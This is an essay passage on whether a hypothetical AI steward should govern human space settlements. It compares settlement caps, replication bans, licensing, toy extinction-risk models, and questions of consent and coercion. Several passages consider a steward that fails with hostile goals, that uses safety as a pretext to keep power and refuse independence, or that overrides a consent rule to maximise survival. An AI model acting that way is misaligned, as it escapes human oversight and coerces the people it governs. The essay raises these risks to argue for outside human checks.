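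A steward might cap the number of settlements. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that advanced AIs may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, because more material resources bring diminishing benefits. Each additional settlement also adds less protection. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the second adds 25 percentage points to the chance that at least one survives, and the tenth adds 0.1. A steward concerned only with survival could therefore stop early, particularly if every new settlement also added some danger, as in the earlier model that peaked at a few settlements. If it also valued keeping options open, it would set a higher cap.

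A cap on the number of settlements would be hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one settlement. Ten towns on Mars that share a power grid and a government may count as one when judging whether humanity would survive a disaster, but as ten if they begin to quarrel. One large settlement could also split into two hostile states without anyone founding a new town. The steward would have to decide whether the cap applied to places, governments or groups with dangerous weapons. It would also have to decide who could found the permitted settlements, and it might have to use force against anyone who exceeded the cap.

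A ban on open-ended replication is easier to defend. Inspectors could examine a probe at the factory but could not reliably control its descendants centuries later. Exploring other stars without replication would also take little energy if Ivliev's small probes were possible. Sending one to each of 10,000 nearby star systems would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, or roughly six hours of humanity's present energy use. To reach all 100 billion or so stars in the Galaxy, a civilization with 500 times humanity's power would need about 14 years of its output, which it could spread over many thousands of years.

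These figures leave out the energy needed for manufacturing and braking and the energy lost in the engines, and a 10-kilogram probe may be too small to do anything useful on arrival. Still, they weaken the claim that a civilization needs self-replicating machines to place backups around many stars. Replication would mean far fewer launches, but a civilization with enough resources might be able to launch every probe itself.

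Ivliev argues that a civilization could forbid open-ended replication while allowing limited copying, probes that do not copy themselves, or closely supervised local manufacturing. A steward could begin with the strictest version of this ban, but it would have to allow some manufacturing because a self-sufficient settlement must renew its own equipment. It would need to distinguish factories that replace a settlement's machines from those that can launch new factories without anybody's approval.

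The steward could also license each stage separately. A crew might begin with an outpost and receive permission for permanent residence once its medical results were good enough. Permission to have weapons-grade nuclear material or the ability to move large asteroids might require an agreement with other worlds. Staged licensing would give people information they could not get by waiting on Earth, while keeping the first steps reversible. The steward's power to refuse would decline as the settlement became independent, so it would need to agree on the most important limits before then.

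### One steward for every settlement

A single AI governing every settlement could prevent wars and stop reckless groups, but one fault in its goals or software could affect all the settlements. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, published in The Conversation, Michael Garrett asks whether artificial superintelligence might stop most civilizations before they can travel widely through space. Building a steward before any independent settlement existed would expose humanity to that danger while everyone was still on Earth.

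In another toy model of the trade-off, each world without a steward has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a 0.3 percent chance of starting a catastrophe that kills everyone everywhere. A steward reduces the chance of self-destruction to 2 percent and prevents the worlds it governs from starting a universal catastrophe, but it has a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that kills everyone under its control.

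| Arrangement | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| One world, no steward | 10.3% |
| One world with a steward | 3.0% |
| Five worlds, no steward | 1.5% |
| Five worlds with one steward | 1.0% |
| Four worlds with a steward and one independent, if a failed steward leaves it alone | 0.4% |
| The same, if a failed steward always destroys it | 1.3% |

The steward greatly improves a single world's chance of survival. Five worlds already protect one another against local disasters, so the steward's own chance of failure accounts for almost all the remaining risk. The steward is still worth having in this example because it prevents universal catastrophes. If those were physically impossible, five worlds without a steward would be about a thousand times less likely to die out than five with one.

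Leaving one settlement outside the system could be the safest arrangement, because its people might survive if the steward failed. With the invented numbers used here, the advantage disappears if a failed steward would destroy the independent settlement more than about two thirds of the time. A steward that stopped working would probably leave the settlement alone, but one with hostile goals, and with spacecraft and weapons all over the solar system, might not. Keeping a settlement independent is consistent with Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that a helpful AI should plan for its own breakdown.

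A steward could run separate copies on different worlds to reduce the risk of a shared failure, but copies with identical software would share the same flaws. Systems with different designs would protect better against such flaws, but they might disagree and even fight each other. De Visscher expects that AIs would merge when they meet, leaving no rogue AIs in the network. Merging would also remove the independence that made the separate systems useful as backups.

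Signal delays limit how quickly the steward can respond to events in distant settlements, so each one would need a local system with wide powers. Settlements beyond the steward's reach might survive if it failed, but it could not rescue them from a local disaster or stop them from building dangerous weapons.

The steward might therefore have a sincere reason to keep people close. But the steward, or the officials and companies that controlled it, could also use safety as an excuse to keep power. Every independent settlement adds some uncertainty, so an authority could always find an argument for refusing one. People could check how the steward treated settlements that outside experts expected to reduce the risk of extinction but that would escape its control. Repeated refusals would suggest that the steward was protecting its authority more than human survival.

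Outside experts could do this only if they could reach their own conclusions. In 1988, Rudolf Albrecht warned that computers and AI could separate knowledge from the people who were supposed to use it, and that humans might become passengers in the systems they had built to expand into space. Ivliev cites this as an early warning about AI's role in such decisions. If the steward alone understood the risk estimates, the public could vote on its policy without being able to judge it. Keeping human researchers and separate computing systems outside the steward's control would be expensive but would give people some chance of noticing a mistake.

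No present system could be trusted with this role. Ivliev noted in 2026 that no AI had yet run a facility beyond Earth for decades on its own, so nobody can predict from experience how one would govern settlements for centuries.

### Consent and compulsion

The scoring rule has no term for consent. Two policies with the same P and g receive the same score, even if one relies on volunteers and the other forces families onto ships. Measures of people's options may capture some of the harm to those forced to go, but a large gain for everyone else could hide it.

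Adults can agree to dangerous work, and many would probably volunteer to live in space. They would be well informed about rockets and radiation, but much less so about raising children or growing old in low gravity, because nobody has done either. They could also agree to go without agreeing to stay. A resident of a lunar base could return to Earth within days, while someone on Mars might have to wait two years for a launch opportunity. Settlers who owed their employer for the journey, or who had become too weak to live on Earth, might have no practical way to return.

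Children born in a settlement would not have agreed to live there. Children on Earth do not choose their birthplace either, but most can breathe outdoors and many can eventually move away. A child who grew up in Martian gravity might never be able to live comfortably on Earth, though nobody yet knows. If the parents had stayed on Earth, they would probably have had different children, so this child might never have existed. That complication, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described, makes it harder to say that the parents harmed the child, but it does not give them a good reason to have children before anyone has tested whether such children are likely to be healthy.

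A self-sufficient settlement would also need people to keep having children, which could put pressure on those who had come as volunteers. A steward determined to keep a small settlement alive might enforce strict rules on who could have children, like those for the simulated crew of 98. Sending more people and a large bank of frozen sperm and eggs would reduce this pressure but require more equipment and launches.

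A mandate would probably require far more people to pay for a settlement than to move there. Governments already tax people for armies and flood defenses that some of them oppose, so a modest tax for a refuge would not be unusual. The tax would be harder to justify if measures on Earth could remove more risk for the same money, or if most of the benefit went to a company that owned the settlement. Taxpayers could reasonably demand to see the risk estimates and to vote on the program again when those estimates changed.

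Forcing people to go would rarely be necessary. A settlement of 1,000 would need about one volunteer for every 8 million people on Earth, and a city of a million would need about one for every 8,000. Some essential skills might still be scarce, but higher pay and training would be the obvious response. Compulsion could also make a settlement less likely to survive. In a pressurized town, a few people brought against their will could do great damage, and guarding against this would take workers away from food production and repairs.

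A block also uses compulsion, because it stops willing people from leaving, and a permanent one would confine their descendants as well. But billions of people on Earth would share the induced risk without having agreed to it. The case for letting settlers go is strong if they would mainly endanger themselves, but other people would have good grounds to object if the settlers wanted to launch self-replicating probes or move asteroids near Earth.

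A settlement that relied on supplies from Earth would have trouble objecting to Earth's decisions, because people on Earth could threaten to stop deliveries. Earth's voters would also far outnumber the settlers, so a simple majority vote across all worlds would give the settlers almost no influence. Before leaving Earth, the first settlers would need guaranteed supplies, a right to return and some form of representation that a larger population could not take away.

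Designers could handle consent by excluding some policies before the steward compared any scores. They might forbid it to force anyone to live in space or have children there, however much that would improve the odds of survival. This rule would still allow a publicly funded settlement program for volunteers and a temporary ban on launches that endangered other people. The designers would still have to decide whether the rule should hold if extinction were otherwise almost certain. A steward that weighed only survival would break it in that case, and people who wanted an absolute rule would have to accept some additional risk of extinction.
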